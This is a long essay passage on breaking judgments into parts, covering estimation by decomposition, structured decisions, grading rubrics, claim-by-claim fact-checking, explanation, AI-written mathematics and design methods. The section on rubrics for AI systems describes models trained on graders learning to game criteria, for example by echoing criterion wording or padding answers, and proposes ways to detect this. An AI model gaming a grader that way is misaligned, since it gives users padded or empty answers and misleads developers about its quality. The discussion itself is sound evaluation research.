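Decomposition can also help people estimate quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students questions such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. About half estimated the total directly. The others estimated the population, average family size, the share of families with cameras, and so on, down to the number of packs per Polaroid owner. Simple arithmetic then produced the total from these estimates.

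Each error is the larger of the estimate and the true answer divided by the smaller, so a perfect answer scores 1. Estimates from parts were significantly better than direct ones in nine of 13 comparisons and worse in one. The gains were largest where the students knew least. In one group, the median direct estimate of American tobacco production was wrong by a factor of 103, while the median estimate from parts was wrong by a factor of 2.1.

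An estimate built from parts can still be very poor. One question was about a contest in which Philadelphia high-school students tried to win a rock concert for their school by sending a radio station the most handwritten postcards. Suppose somebody guesses that 4.8 million people live in the area, that 7 percent of them are in high school, that 20 percent of those took part, and that each sent 50 cards. That gives about 3.4 million cards, but the true number was 66.5 million, roughly 20 times as many. The first two numbers are easy to estimate, but if 20 percent of students did take part, they sent nearly a thousand cards each on average. The median estimate from parts was wrong by a factor of 148 in one group and 185 in another. The median direct estimates were worse, wrong by factors of 831 and 351.

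Two decades later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found that the method can also do harm. They expected it to help mainly with very large, unfamiliar numbers, which people have little feeling for. For example, the 1975 article misprinted the answer to the postcard question as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without questioning it. MacGregor and Armstrong gave 280 people ten questions, and the table shows the typical error factor for five of the questions.

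| Quantity (United States) | Correct answer | Direct estimate | Estimate from parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |

Estimates from parts were better for five of the six large quantities and worse for three of the four small ones. The harm to the Argentine estimates was statistically significant, but not every difference was. People disagreed about each part of the Argentine question as widely as about the total, so the parts were no easier to estimate. Errors in the parts were also related. Overestimating two factors by 20 percent each makes their product 44 percent too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

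MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* (2001), therefore recommends decomposition only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the same question in several ways and combining the results. According to Green and colleagues, the review found overall that decomposition reduced error by 42 percent where uncertainty was high, based on 15 tests in three studies.

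A transit planner could use this rule to forecast ridership on a new bus line. She can get the number of people near the stops from a census, and she might learn from a survey how many of them travel in the right direction. The share who would choose the bus may be as uncertain as total ridership, in which case multiplying won't improve her forecast much, but splitting the forecast would still show her colleagues which number to argue about.

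### Saving the verdict for last

There is some evidence for keeping the overall judgment alongside the sum that Dawes would replace it with. In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then serving in the Israeli Army, noticed that interviewers' overall ratings of recruits poorly predicted their later success. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including punctuality, sociability and sense of duty. A simple average of the six scores predicted performance better than an intuitive evaluation from an unstructured interview. An intuitive rating that the interviewer made after scoring the traits was also useful, and combining it with the average gave the best predictions.

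*A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony, 2019) builds on this result and recommends a similar procedure for company decisions. Suppose a board is deciding whether to buy a competitor. It first lists the few questions that matter, such as expected savings, hidden liabilities and the quality of the management team. Staff investigate each question and rate it using only the facts about it, without considering how important the question is. The board then reviews the ratings one at a time. Members may discuss the deal as a whole only after all the ratings are on display, and then they vote.

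The delay is meant to stop early impressions from influencing later judgments. For example, an investor who has just seen an impressive product demonstration may rate the company's managers too highly. Some questions also come first because a bad answer decides the overall judgment. If a new technology doesn't work, a low price can't compensate for that, although it would if the scores were simply added up.

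Kahneman and colleagues advise against giving the ratings explicit weights, partly because the factors may interact and partly because executives reject formulas that leave no room for intuition. The second reason is about what executives will accept, not accuracy, and what they accept may change. Dawes once proposed a points system for dividing cuts to graduate fellowships at Oregon and was told that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later, the committee found it politically and ethically impossible to cut fellowships by intuition and adopted such a system.

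Dozens of studies provide strong evidence for structured job interviews, but the evidence for company strategy is much weaker. Members of one venture capital firm said that the procedure saved time and had led to several better investments, but Kahneman and colleagues say any measurable effects will take years to assess. The procedure also does little to reduce the human remainder, because people still choose the questions, rate every answer and make the final decision. If it works, they make better decisions with about the same effort.

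### Criteria that nobody listed

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no preset list of criteria can be complete, because experienced markers find criteria in students' work that no such list contained. In notes for a lecture on the same theme, he contrasts scoring against a list with a holistic method, in which the marker first judges the whole and then explains that judgment. He thinks scoring against lists rests on weak theory and so often produces unsound judgments.

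Suppose a history teacher sets an essay on why a certain reform failed, and her rubric has lines for argument, evidence, structure and style. One student shows that the reform didn't fail, and that everyone thought it had because they relied on a miscopied table. No line of the rubric covers this, so the teacher can either count it under "argument", where it earns at most a few extra points, or ignore the rubric.

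Much of what Dawes reports is compatible with this, since he also says that people are best at knowing what to look for. They disagree about whether to fix the factors before anyone scores a case, as Dawes's formulas do, or to keep adding new ones, as Sadler's markers do. Dawes has a good argument that adding them later is unfair. If a committee admits an applicant with a low total because she has a special talent, it must reject someone with a higher total, who may have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for. The history teacher could answer this by adding a line for challenging the question and rereading every essay with that in mind, which is practical for 30 essays but not for 30,000.

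The statistical studies can't settle this disagreement. Dawes found no study in which expert judgment had beaten a formula when both used "the same codable input variables", but that comparison leaves out anything an expert noticed that nobody had coded. The army interviews are some evidence that such observations have value, because the average of the six scores predicted performance best when combined with the interviewers' final impressions.

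Dawes's studies also had an outcome to check against, such as a grade, a diagnosis or a survival time. Without one, nobody can show that adding up scores for the parts is more accurate than judging the whole. Dawes gives the example of a graduate school that might really want to predict "professional self-actualization", which has no precise definition and would take at least 20 years to observe. He still suggests adding up the factors that probably contribute to it. That is reasonable when people agree on what the factors are and whether each one helps or hurts, and when the factors don't conflict with each other. But he is extrapolating from cases that had an outcome to check against.

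The Oregon study suggests a partial solution. It measured how students turned out by the opinions of professors, about six per student on average, who had taught them for up to several years. So the sum of the scores was predicting a later overall judgment by people who knew much more than the admissions committee had. A similar test could work for other tasks that need judgment. Kitchen designers could score their plans on a fixed list of factors, ask each family a year after the renovation how they like the result, and see whether the sum of the scores predicted the answers better than the designer's overall impression did. The test would be slow, and it would work less well for a transit system, whose riders want different things.

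Adding up scores also works only if each factor affects the total in the same direction regardless of the others. A kitchen island is an advantage in a large room and an obstacle in a small one, so no single weight for "has an island" can be right. A sum can still approximate some interactions. The experimenters' formula for the ellipses in Dawes's table consisted entirely of products of size, shape and shade, yet a plain sum had a correlation of 0.97 with it. In that formula, though, more of any factor always raised the total. The oven and drawer that can't open together interact differently, because each is an asset only without the other.

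### Rubrics for AI systems

AI developers now use rubrics to test and train their systems. HealthBench (2025) uses them to score AI systems' answers to health questions, and PaperBench (2025) uses them to score attempts to reproduce research papers. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues use rubric scores as the reward when training a model. Wei thinks fast scoring drives progress, and this method would extend such scoring to work that has no single right answer. People write the criteria, and another model can apply them to as many attempts as training requires.

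The lessons from Denver apply to writing the criteria. A rubric for medical answers that has one line for "mentions side effects" and another for "warns about adverse reactions" counts nearly the same thing twice. Adding up the points can also let minor strengths outweigh a serious failure. Suppose somebody describes symptoms of a heart attack, and a rubric gives five points for telling them to call an ambulance and one point each for nine lesser things, such as clear language. An answer that meets all nine but doesn't mention the ambulance gets 9 points out of 14, while one that mentions it and meets three of the others gets 8. A make-or-break rule like the one for company boards would fix this, but the person writing the rubric has to know which lines need it.

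It is also hard to tell from agreement rates whether a model applies the criteria as an expert would. If experts find that answers meet 80 percent of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as met will agree with them 80 percent of the time without reading the answers. But a grader that makes many mistakes can still be useful if the mistakes are random. Suppose a rubric has 50 equally weighted criteria, and the grader gets one verdict in five wrong at random. An answer that truly meets 40 criteria will still outscore one that meets 30 more than 90 percent of the time.

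When a model is trained on a grader's scores, the grader's consistent mistakes matter more than its random ones. If the grader gives credit whenever an answer uses the words of a criterion, the model will learn to use those words, whether or not it has anything useful to say. A model can also learn bad habits from a perfect grader if the list of criteria is incomplete. For example, it can meet every criterion about side effects by listing all the known ones, and there may be no criterion that penalizes taking up a worried reader's time. Developers can add a criterion for brevity, but only after somebody has read the answers and noticed the problem.

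The formulas in Dawes's studies mostly didn't face this pressure. The patients weren't trying to raise their totals, and the students had earned most of their grades before anyone put them into a formula. Training, however, adjusts a model to the formula thousands of times. The model's answers can end up like the eight Denver bullets, where doing better on one criterion means doing worse on another. In a 300-word answer, for example, every extra warning leaves less room for the explanation. The weights then matter a great deal, although they hardly mattered when the rubric was only used to sort good answers from bad ones.

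Developers could try to fix these problems with methods that people use to protect their own judgments. They could write two rubrics independently, as MacGregor recommends for estimates, then train the model on one and track its score on both. If only the score on the training rubric rises, the model is probably learning the rubric rather than the task. Developers could also leave an overall judgment until the end, as Kahneman's interviewers did, and have people who haven't seen the scores compare answers from before and after training. This needn't take many comparisons. If the two sets were equally good, the newer answers would almost always win between 43 and 57 percent of 200 comparisons, so a 60 percent preference would be clear evidence of a difference.

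Developers would have to repeat the comparison after each round of training, and the people making it would need to know the subject well enough not to be misled by a polished answer. If they overrate long lists of side effects as the grader does, the score and their verdict will rise together even if the answers are no better.

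## Can an explanation be checked one claim at a time?

Besides using a rubric, a checker can split an explanation into single statements and look each one up. Developers often check long answers from AI systems this way, following a pattern set by *FActScore* (2023). A model splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. A person or another model then decides whether a reference source supports each fact, and the text's score is the share of facts supported.

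*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) gives an example with three sentences about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The sentences mention delays, budget constraints and concerns about the engine and stealth, then name two factors the aircraft's success will depend on. FActScore's splitter turns them into eight claims. If a source supports seven, the passage scores 7/8. One of the eight reads "One factor is its performance in combat situations", which nobody can check on its own because it omits what the factor affects. Another splitter, VeriScore, keeps only statements that a search could verify. It returns five claims and drops the sentence about success.

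The writer could also raise the score to 1/1 by deleting everything except the statement that the aircraft has had development problems. *FActScore* acknowledges that a model may score higher by writing fewer facts, because the method measures precision but not recall. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, says the method assumes that it is beyond debate whether the source supports a fact, that the source doesn't contradict itself, and that every fact matters equally. The last assumption rarely holds for an explanation, because its central cause matters more than a date.

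Newer versions change parts of the method. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), a system called SAFE runs a Google search for each fact. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, weights facts by risk. Its developers compared 120 randomly chosen segments with the claims extracted from them and found problems in 11, most of them minor. Correcting those 11 changed their scores by 0.07 on average, so the extraction worked fairly well, at least for this sort of answer.

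### When cutting helps the checker

Splitting a text into pieces can make the final verdict worse, even when the split is good. Hu and colleagues compared checkers that judged a whole text with the same checkers judging it in pieces. The table gives their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on supported texts and on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50 percent.

| Text | Checker | Whole text | Cut by FActScore's splitter |
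|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore (weaker) | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck (stronger) | 80.0 | 71.1 |
| The same claims with the sentences before them | MiniCheck | 55.5 | 55.9 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini (strongest) | 65.3 | 57.9 |

Splitting text into shorter claims helped the weak checker slightly and hurt the strong ones, except on longer texts, where it made little difference to MiniCheck's balanced accuracy. On the ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck improved a lot on another measure, F1, which combines precision and recall. Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to a trade-off in which shorter claims are easier to judge, but each cut can distort the meaning and each extra search can bring back the wrong evidence. A strong checker gains little from shorter claims, so the added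 errors outweigh the benefit.

Under their rule for combining verdicts, one error can change the result. Each claim gets a score from 0 to 1, and the text passes if the harmonic mean of the scores, an average that low values pull down sharply, is above 0.5. Suppose a text makes eight claims, all true, and the checker gives seven of them 0.95 but finds the wrong web page for the eighth and gives it 0.1. The harmonic mean is about 0.46, so the text fails.

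Better splitting recovers some of the lost accuracy. When a model checked FActScore's splits for faults and revised them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9 to 67.0 percent, slightly above its accuracy on whole texts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) trains a small model to choose how finely to split claims for a particular checker. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) finds that splitting helps only when each smaller claim comes with evidence that matches it. If the checker sees the same evidence for every claim, splitting can make it less accurate.

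Most of these checkers date from 2024 or earlier, and according to Hu and colleagues, stronger ones should gain even less from splitting claims. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting made almost no difference when GPT-4 did the checking, although it took two to four times as long. The better reason to split claims now is that it shows people where an error is. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* leaves open whether this helps human fact-checkers or just gives them more to read.

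### True statements that mislead

A text can mislead without containing a false statement. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives the example of a couple, Amy and Mike. Mike was violent, the two broke up, and Amy later went out with John. If a retelling puts the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event happened.

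Zheng and colleagues built 1,303 test items of this kind from transcripts of television series and from books, each with a correct summary. A model listed the events of the summary in order, and a program shuffled the list. The model then wrote a new text one event at a time, with the instruction that each event happened after the previous ones. The items had four levels of difficulty. In a ten-event story, which has 45 pairs of events, the easiest level reversed the order of 36 to 40 pairs and the hardest only 3 to 6. People who read 200 of the shuffled texts found that nearly all kept the events intact but changed the meaning.

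The researchers measured how often a checker gives the correct summary a higher score than a misleading one, so guessing gets 50 percent. FActScore got 50.45 percent, which is close to what its design implies, because the two versions contain the same facts and even a perfect checker of single facts would score them equally. The best sentence-by-sentence checker got 56.63 percent. GPT-4o-mini, which also did FActScore's checking, got 64.23 percent when it read the whole text. Newer models would probably do better at reading the whole text, but a better model wouldn't fix a method that ignores order.

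Zheng and colleagues then added a check on order in a system called DoveScore. It separates events from descriptive facts, such as a person's job, and verifies both. It then multiplies the score for events by the share of event pairs that the text puts in the right order. DoveScore got 65.25 percent, about 15 points above FActScore but only one point above the same model reading the whole text. At the hardest level, the best model reading the whole text still beat it.

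The formula also gives every pair of events the same weight. Suppose the story about Amy has eight events and two descriptive facts, all accurate, and the writer misplaces only the outing, putting it before the violence and the break-up. That puts 2 of the 28 pairs in the wrong order, and the score drops from 1 to about 0.94. If the writer instead gets the order right but Amy's job wrong, the score drops to 0.90. The formula therefore penalises a wrong job title more than a retelling that shifts the blame for the violence onto the victim.

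### Causes, omissions and who chooses them

A checker could also look for causal links by writing down what a text implies, such as "the outing led to the violence", and searching the source for support. This works when a model notices the implication. Splitting the text into claims makes that harder, since Hu and colleagues found that the splits sometimes leave out causal and comparative links. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a model that kept accepting statements with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them.

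Omissions are harder to check, because every explanation has to leave things out. In Zheng and colleagues' test, the sources average about 4,200 words and the texts about them 260, so even a perfect summary of that length is about 94 percent shorter than its source. A checker can list everything that a summary leaves out, but almost all of it should be left out. People can't easily spot the few omissions that matter, either. Ought's judges, for example, approved film claims without noticing that key evidence was missing.

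Suppose someone asks how to relieve a pet's pain, and the answer is accurate about dogs but doesn't mention that paracetamol can kill cats. The omission is harmless if the pet is a dog but could be fatal if it is a cat. Comparing the answer with its source can't show whether the omission matters, because the source is the same in both cases. Vets could list the warnings that every such answer must include, and a machine could check for them. This would work well for safety warnings because the same few dangers matter to many people. It would help much less when readers want to understand something, because what they need to know depends on what puzzles them.

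### One question with two answers

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made this dependence part of his account of explanation in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question and argued that the words of the question don't fully determine what is being asked. That also depends on the alternatives the asker has in mind (the contrast) and the kind of reason that would count as an answer (the standard of relevance).

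Suppose a city stops running buses along Mill Street, and two residents ask why at a public meeting. One of them rode the bus all last year and wants to know why it stopped this year. The right answer for her is that the board voted to move money to busier routes. The other has noticed that buses still run along Oak Street, which looks just as quiet. The right answer for him is that Mill Street had 40 riders a day and Oak Street had 400.

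Both answers are true, so a fact-by-fact checker would accept each of them whichever resident received it. If the city swapped them, though, neither resident would have an explanation. The vote applied to the whole network, so it can't explain why the city kept buses on one street and cut them on the other. Mill Street had the same 40 riders last year, so the low number doesn't explain why the buses stopped this year.

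The standard of relevance can differ even when the contrast is the same. A councillor and a lawyer might both ask why the buses stopped this year. The councillor wants the board's reasons, while the lawyer wants to know which rule gave the board the power to stop them.

Some of this becomes checkable once the asker states the contrast. A machine can then look up whether the cause an answer cites was present in one case and absent in the other. The ridership figures pass this test for the second resident and fail it for the first. But people often don't state the contrast, and sometimes they don't know enough to choose a good one. A resident who asks why Mill Street lost its buses may not realise that the city redrew every route. A good explainer would tell her, and that would change her question.

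An objection to this view is that it lets the asker decide too much. If someone thinks the positions of the planets are relevant to bus routes, a true statement about Saturn would seem to count as an explanation for him. One reply is that the asker chooses which kind of reason he wants, but not whether a reason of that kind made a difference. Saturn had no effect on the board's vote, even if he thinks it is relevant. On this reading, we can still check whether a stated reason made a difference.

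### Proofs that people can pass on

Mathematics is a good test of how much correctness contributes to an explanation. If an explanation were only a set of correct claims in the right order, a computer-checked proof in Lean would be an ideal explanation.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had already argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal correctness is not what convinces mathematicians. They were criticising the formal verification of software. They wrote that "the proof of a theorem is a message". The mathematician tells colleagues about it, then writes it up and sends it to referees. Readers who believe it restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. The theorem becomes established by surviving this process, which is slow and lets some errors through. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour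 any map so that neighbouring regions differ, and no one found its fatal flaw for eleven years.

De Millo and colleagues thought that long formal verifications could never go through this process, because nobody would read them. They were too pessimistic in calling fully automated verification "out of the question", since Lean now checks proofs of research-level results. Their logical objection has held up better. Requirements start as informal ideas that somebody has to translate into formal language, and no formal check can confirm that the translation is faithful.

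Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken eventually settled the four-colour problem with a controversial proof that relied on a massive computer calculation. Thurston (1994), in *On proof and progress in mathematics*, thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true. He thought people knew it was true and still wanted to understand why. He argued that mathematicians succeed when they help people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics", and that producing theorems is not the goal in itself.

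Thurston's main example is the derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes. He lists seven ways to think of it, including the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object and what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. He says the differences between such ideas start to disappear once people translate them into precise definitions. Claim-by-claim checking may therefore treat the slope and the speed as two accurate statements of the same fact, even though one may make the idea clear to a student while the other means nothing to them. He also gives a highly technical version to show that a picture that is clear to one person can intimidate another.

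The length of a good explanation also depends on its audience. According to Thurston, one specialist can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a talk and 15 or 20 pages in a paper, which specialists need hours or days to read. Conversation is faster because people can draw, gesture and ask about whatever they don't follow.

Thurston had a stake in the debate. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) notes that people who quote his essay often forget its context. He was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used as an example a grand result of his whose proof he never fully published. Jaffe and Quinn answered in *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* that someone of Thurston's extraordinary ability should be very careful about extrapolating from his own experience to what others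 need. He might reach a satisfactory understanding informally, but other mathematicians might need the rigorous proof to do so. This objection fits van Fraassen's view well, because it makes the value of a proof depend on who is reading it.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, grouped into 372 families of related results. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* (2026) reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, write that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 percent of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27 percent.

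They also report that 42 percent come with a complete Lean proof. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* gives a figure of 300 formalised results. The figures agree if the percentage refers to the 722 manuscripts, since 300 is about 42 percent of 722. The correctness of these results is about as secure as a machine can make it, except that when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. De Millo and colleagues said this step would always remain informal.

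The rest depend on ordinary checking. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI withdrew three papers the day after the release because a sign error in one also affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics.

Mathematicians' reactions to OpenAI's AI-generated manuscripts show how separate the truth of a result is from its explanation. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) quotes Alex Kontorovich saying that it would bring a human an instant Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. He was praising what the model proved, not how clearly the paper explains it. People had edited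 that paper for readability, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Others commented on whether people can understand the papers. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read a solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it in the bin. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton writes that the papers "vary wildly in quality", judging from a glance, and that those on the problems he cares about will take months to check and digest. Nicholas Williams, who thinks mathematicians have learned many new facts from the release, writes there that "the end goal must always be human understanding".

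Roman Sauer had a very different experience with two of OpenAI's solutions, which he calls "deeply creative". The problems they solve are, in his view, as far apart as they could be, but both solutions draw on a technique of his that replaces a geometric shape with a related object from another branch of mathematics. He had already used it in unexpected places. Knowing the technique probably helped him. A reader who didn't know it could follow the same correct steps and have no idea why the proof goes that way.

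These reactions come from the first days, when few people had read much, and nobody has counted how many of the papers specialists can follow. Human mathematicians also write papers that are hard to read, and Thurston complained that most of the audience at an average mathematics talk gets little from it. Obscure proofs can also become easier to understand. De Millo and colleagues describe how Paul Cohen used a technique called forcing to prove a theorem about sets in 1964, and it was so radical that hardly anyone understood the proof. Others reinterpreted it in more familiar terms, and by 1979 graduate students studied it routinely. Specialists could do the same for OpenAI's proofs, but with hundreds arriving at once, they may have time for only a few.

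OpenAI seems to accept that the explanations need work. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company plans workshops on understanding the results and that future releases should explain them better. When a theorem has a Lean proof, whoever writes the explanation can concentrate on the ideas, leaving out routine steps or using a picture instead of a formula, without making readers wonder whether the theorem is true.

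People could test such an explanation by checking what readers can do after reading it. For example, mathematicians from the field could read it and then try to prove a related result that it doesn't contain, and Lean could check their proofs. This would be much closer to Thurston's measure of success than counting correct statements. The result would hold only for similar readers, so an explanation that works for specialists might fail for students. The test would also take a lot of time, because if three specialists each spent two days on each of the 722 manuscripts, the reading alone would take 4,332 working days, or about 20 years of one person's work.

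## Can a design be divided into requirements that are tested separately?

Designers can usually write down many of their requirements before they draw anything, while people can rarely list the requirements for an explanation in advance. A bridge must carry a certain load, and a kitchen must have room for a dishwasher. If people could test every requirement separately, a good design would be much easier to find.

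Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, uses a safe to show how much easier it is to find a solution when each part can be tested separately. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who can test only complete combinations faces 10^20 of them and will try about half, on average, before the safe opens. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, he can set the dials one at a time and needs about 500 tries on average.

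When each dial on a lock clicks at its correct setting, a thief can easily test the dials separately. The clicks help so much because the dials don't affect each other. If turning the fourth dial changed the correct setting of the seventh, the thief would have to keep returning to dials he had already set.

### Rooms and cubicles

Simon thought that most complex systems lie between these extremes. He describes a building with perfectly insulated outside walls, fairly well insulated walls between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. At first every cubicle has a different temperature. After several hours the cubicles within each room are almost equally warm, although the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

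He called such a system nearly decomposable because the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over a short period, and over a long period it depends only on their aggregate behavior. Once the temperature within each room has evened out, one thermometer per room is enough to describe how heat moves through the building.

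A team designing one part of such a system would need only a few summary facts about the rest. For example, the engineer planning a bus depot needs to know how many buses return each night, but not which streets they used. Checking would also be easier, because checkers could concentrate on pairs of parts within the same group. If the 50 parts in the earlier example fall into five groups of ten, only 225 of their 1,225 pairs lie inside a group.

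Simon uses a parable to explain why he expects systems of this type. Two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, make watches with 1,000 parts, and their customers keep phoning. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten of the larger units into a watch, so he loses only a few minutes' work to each call. If there is a 1 percent chance of a call each time either man adds a part, Simon estimates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long to finish a watch. The exact figure is nearer 2,000, because Simon counted five parts' work instead of ten for each unit that Hora completes, but the difference is still large enough to put Tempus out of business.

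On this argument, nearly decomposable systems are common in nature because complex things without stable parts rarely had time to form. Simon acknowledges that such systems are a vanishingly small share of all conceivable systems. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across their subsystems, and that Simon hoped these would matter less. He had some reason to hope so for living things, because evolution has had a long time to remove the unstable ones, but a new transit plan has not been through a similar process.

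### A list of misfits

Alexander (1964), an architect, tried in *Notes on the Synthesis of Form* to find the natural divisions in a design problem before anyone started solving it. He thought many problems had become too complex for one person's intuition. Even the materials for a vacuum cleaner have to meet four requirements: they should be few so that assembly is efficient, suit each part so that the machine works well, be easy to join, and be cheap. Five of the six pairs of requirements conflict. For example, using different materials makes the joints complicated, and the cheapest material for each part may satisfy none of the other requirements. A designer can work through these conflicts in her head, but designing a town is too complex for that.

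Alexander defines good fit in a design as the absence of *misfits*. He does so because he thinks people can easily name what is wrong with a house, such as a front door that is hard to find or a grill that spits fat into the cook's eye, but find it almost impossible to say what makes a house right. He thinks this is much like making a metal surface flat. An engineer can rub the surface against a perfectly flat block covered in ink, grind off the high spots where the ink sticks, and repeat until no marks appear. The ink marks only the high spots, so the engineer recognizes flatness by the absence of marks.

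This definition also makes the list of requirements shorter. A complete specification of a matching button would have to include its size and colour, but also that it isn't made of paper and doesn't carry an enormous electric charge. People leave out the charge because no button in the box has one. Alexander recommends listing only the misfits that seem most likely, and says that designers can't do better. The list then depends on what people have already seen go wrong.

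The designer then decides which pairs of misfits interact, meaning that what she does about one affects the other. A computer divides the list into groups. According to the newsletter The Making of Making Sense, it does this by cutting as few connections as possible. The designer draws a simple diagram that solves each small group, then combines the diagrams step by step into a plan for the whole.

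Alexander's worked example was the redesign of an Indian village of 600 people, with 141 requirements and about 1,400 interactions between them. Those requirements form 9,870 pairs, so roughly one pair in seven interacted. If a designer spent a minute on each pair, checking them all would take about 165 hours. A computer grouped the requirements, but people wrote them and decided which ones interacted.

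### Six requirements for a kitchen

A small kitchen shows how the method works. Suppose the family and their designer list six possible misfits and mark the pairs that interact.

| | Possible misfit | Interacts with |
|---|---|---|
| A | The cook has her back to the family | B, C, D |
| B | People walk through the cook's workspace | A, C |
| C | The hob is far from the sink | A, B |
| D | Cooking fumes fill the room | A, E, F |
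| E | The extractor fan is too loud for conversation | D, F |
| F | The fan draws out too much warm air in winter | D, E |

The first three requirements are about layout. A hob on an island lets the cook face the table, but it is in the way of people going to the garden door and farther from the sink. The last three are about air. A stronger fan removes more fumes, but it is louder and removes more heat, while a quieter fan has to run for longer. One interaction connects the two sets, because fumes escape more easily from a hob in the middle of the room than from one against a wall.

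Seven of the 15 pairs interact. Six items can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. Separating A, B and C from D, E and F cuts only the connection between A and D. The other nine ways each cut four or five connections, so the computer would choose the first division, into layout and air.

Two designers can now work separately. One puts the hob on an island facing the table, with a wide passage behind it and the sink close by. The other chooses a small, quiet fan and tests it on the wall above a hob, where it clears the fumes without cooling the room. Every requirement passes its test, but when the family cooks, fumes from the island fill the room because the fan is on the far wall.

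The method identifies the connection it cut, so the designers can prevent this. They can first decide where the hob goes, then tell the designer of the fan. The hob's position is the only fact about the layout that she needs, like the single temperature reading for a room in Simon's building. This is practical because only one connection crosses the boundary. If all six requirements affected each other, any division into two groups of three would cut nine connections, and each designer would need to know almost everything the other was doing.

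The number of connections also doesn't measure how much each one matters. In this kitchen, the grouping rule cuts only one connection, and that one ruins the result.

### Why Alexander gave up the procedure

Steadman, an architectural scholar, calls the method paradoxical in *The Evolution of Designs* (1979). He questions how a designer can imagine whether some aspect of a form will misfit its surroundings. In the kitchen list, for example, the designer marked A and D as interacting because she assumed that the cook would face the family from an island. If the family instead moved the table to where the cook could see it from the wall, the fumes would be no harder to clear. Some of the marks therefore depend on the solution they are supposed to help her find.

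Alexander soon changed his mind, and in his essay "A City Is Not a Tree" (1965) he rejected the idea of dividing a complex design problem into groups that don't overlap. He had already written in his book that designers should consider several overlapping boundaries at once, but that he would keep to one at a time for simplicity. In the kitchen, the hob belongs with both the layout and the air, and putting it in only one group causes the trouble.

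In a 1971 preface, he went further. He had come to think the mathematics was unnecessary, since designers could find the diagrams, which he now called patterns, by thinking about their experience of buildings. He was sorry that people had made a cult of his procedure, and wrote, "I reject the whole idea of design methods as a subject of study". He thought it absurd to study designing without practising it.

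Alexander still believed in separate parts. He wrote that patterns are powerful because they are independent, so people can improve them one at a time and combine them freely. They work only if the forces inside each pattern interact densely with each other and weakly with everything else, which is close to Simon's condition. But he no longer thought that finding such parts required a formal procedure. If he was right, dividing a design is a skilled human decision that belongs in the human remainder, even when people can check every part afterwards.

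A design can also satisfy every requirement on a list and still seem like the work of several people who never met. Such a design lacks what software engineers call *conceptual integrity*, a term associated with Fred Brooks, which means that one consistent set of ideas runs through the whole system. In a kitchen, this might mean that all the cupboards open the same way.

### Code that passes its tests

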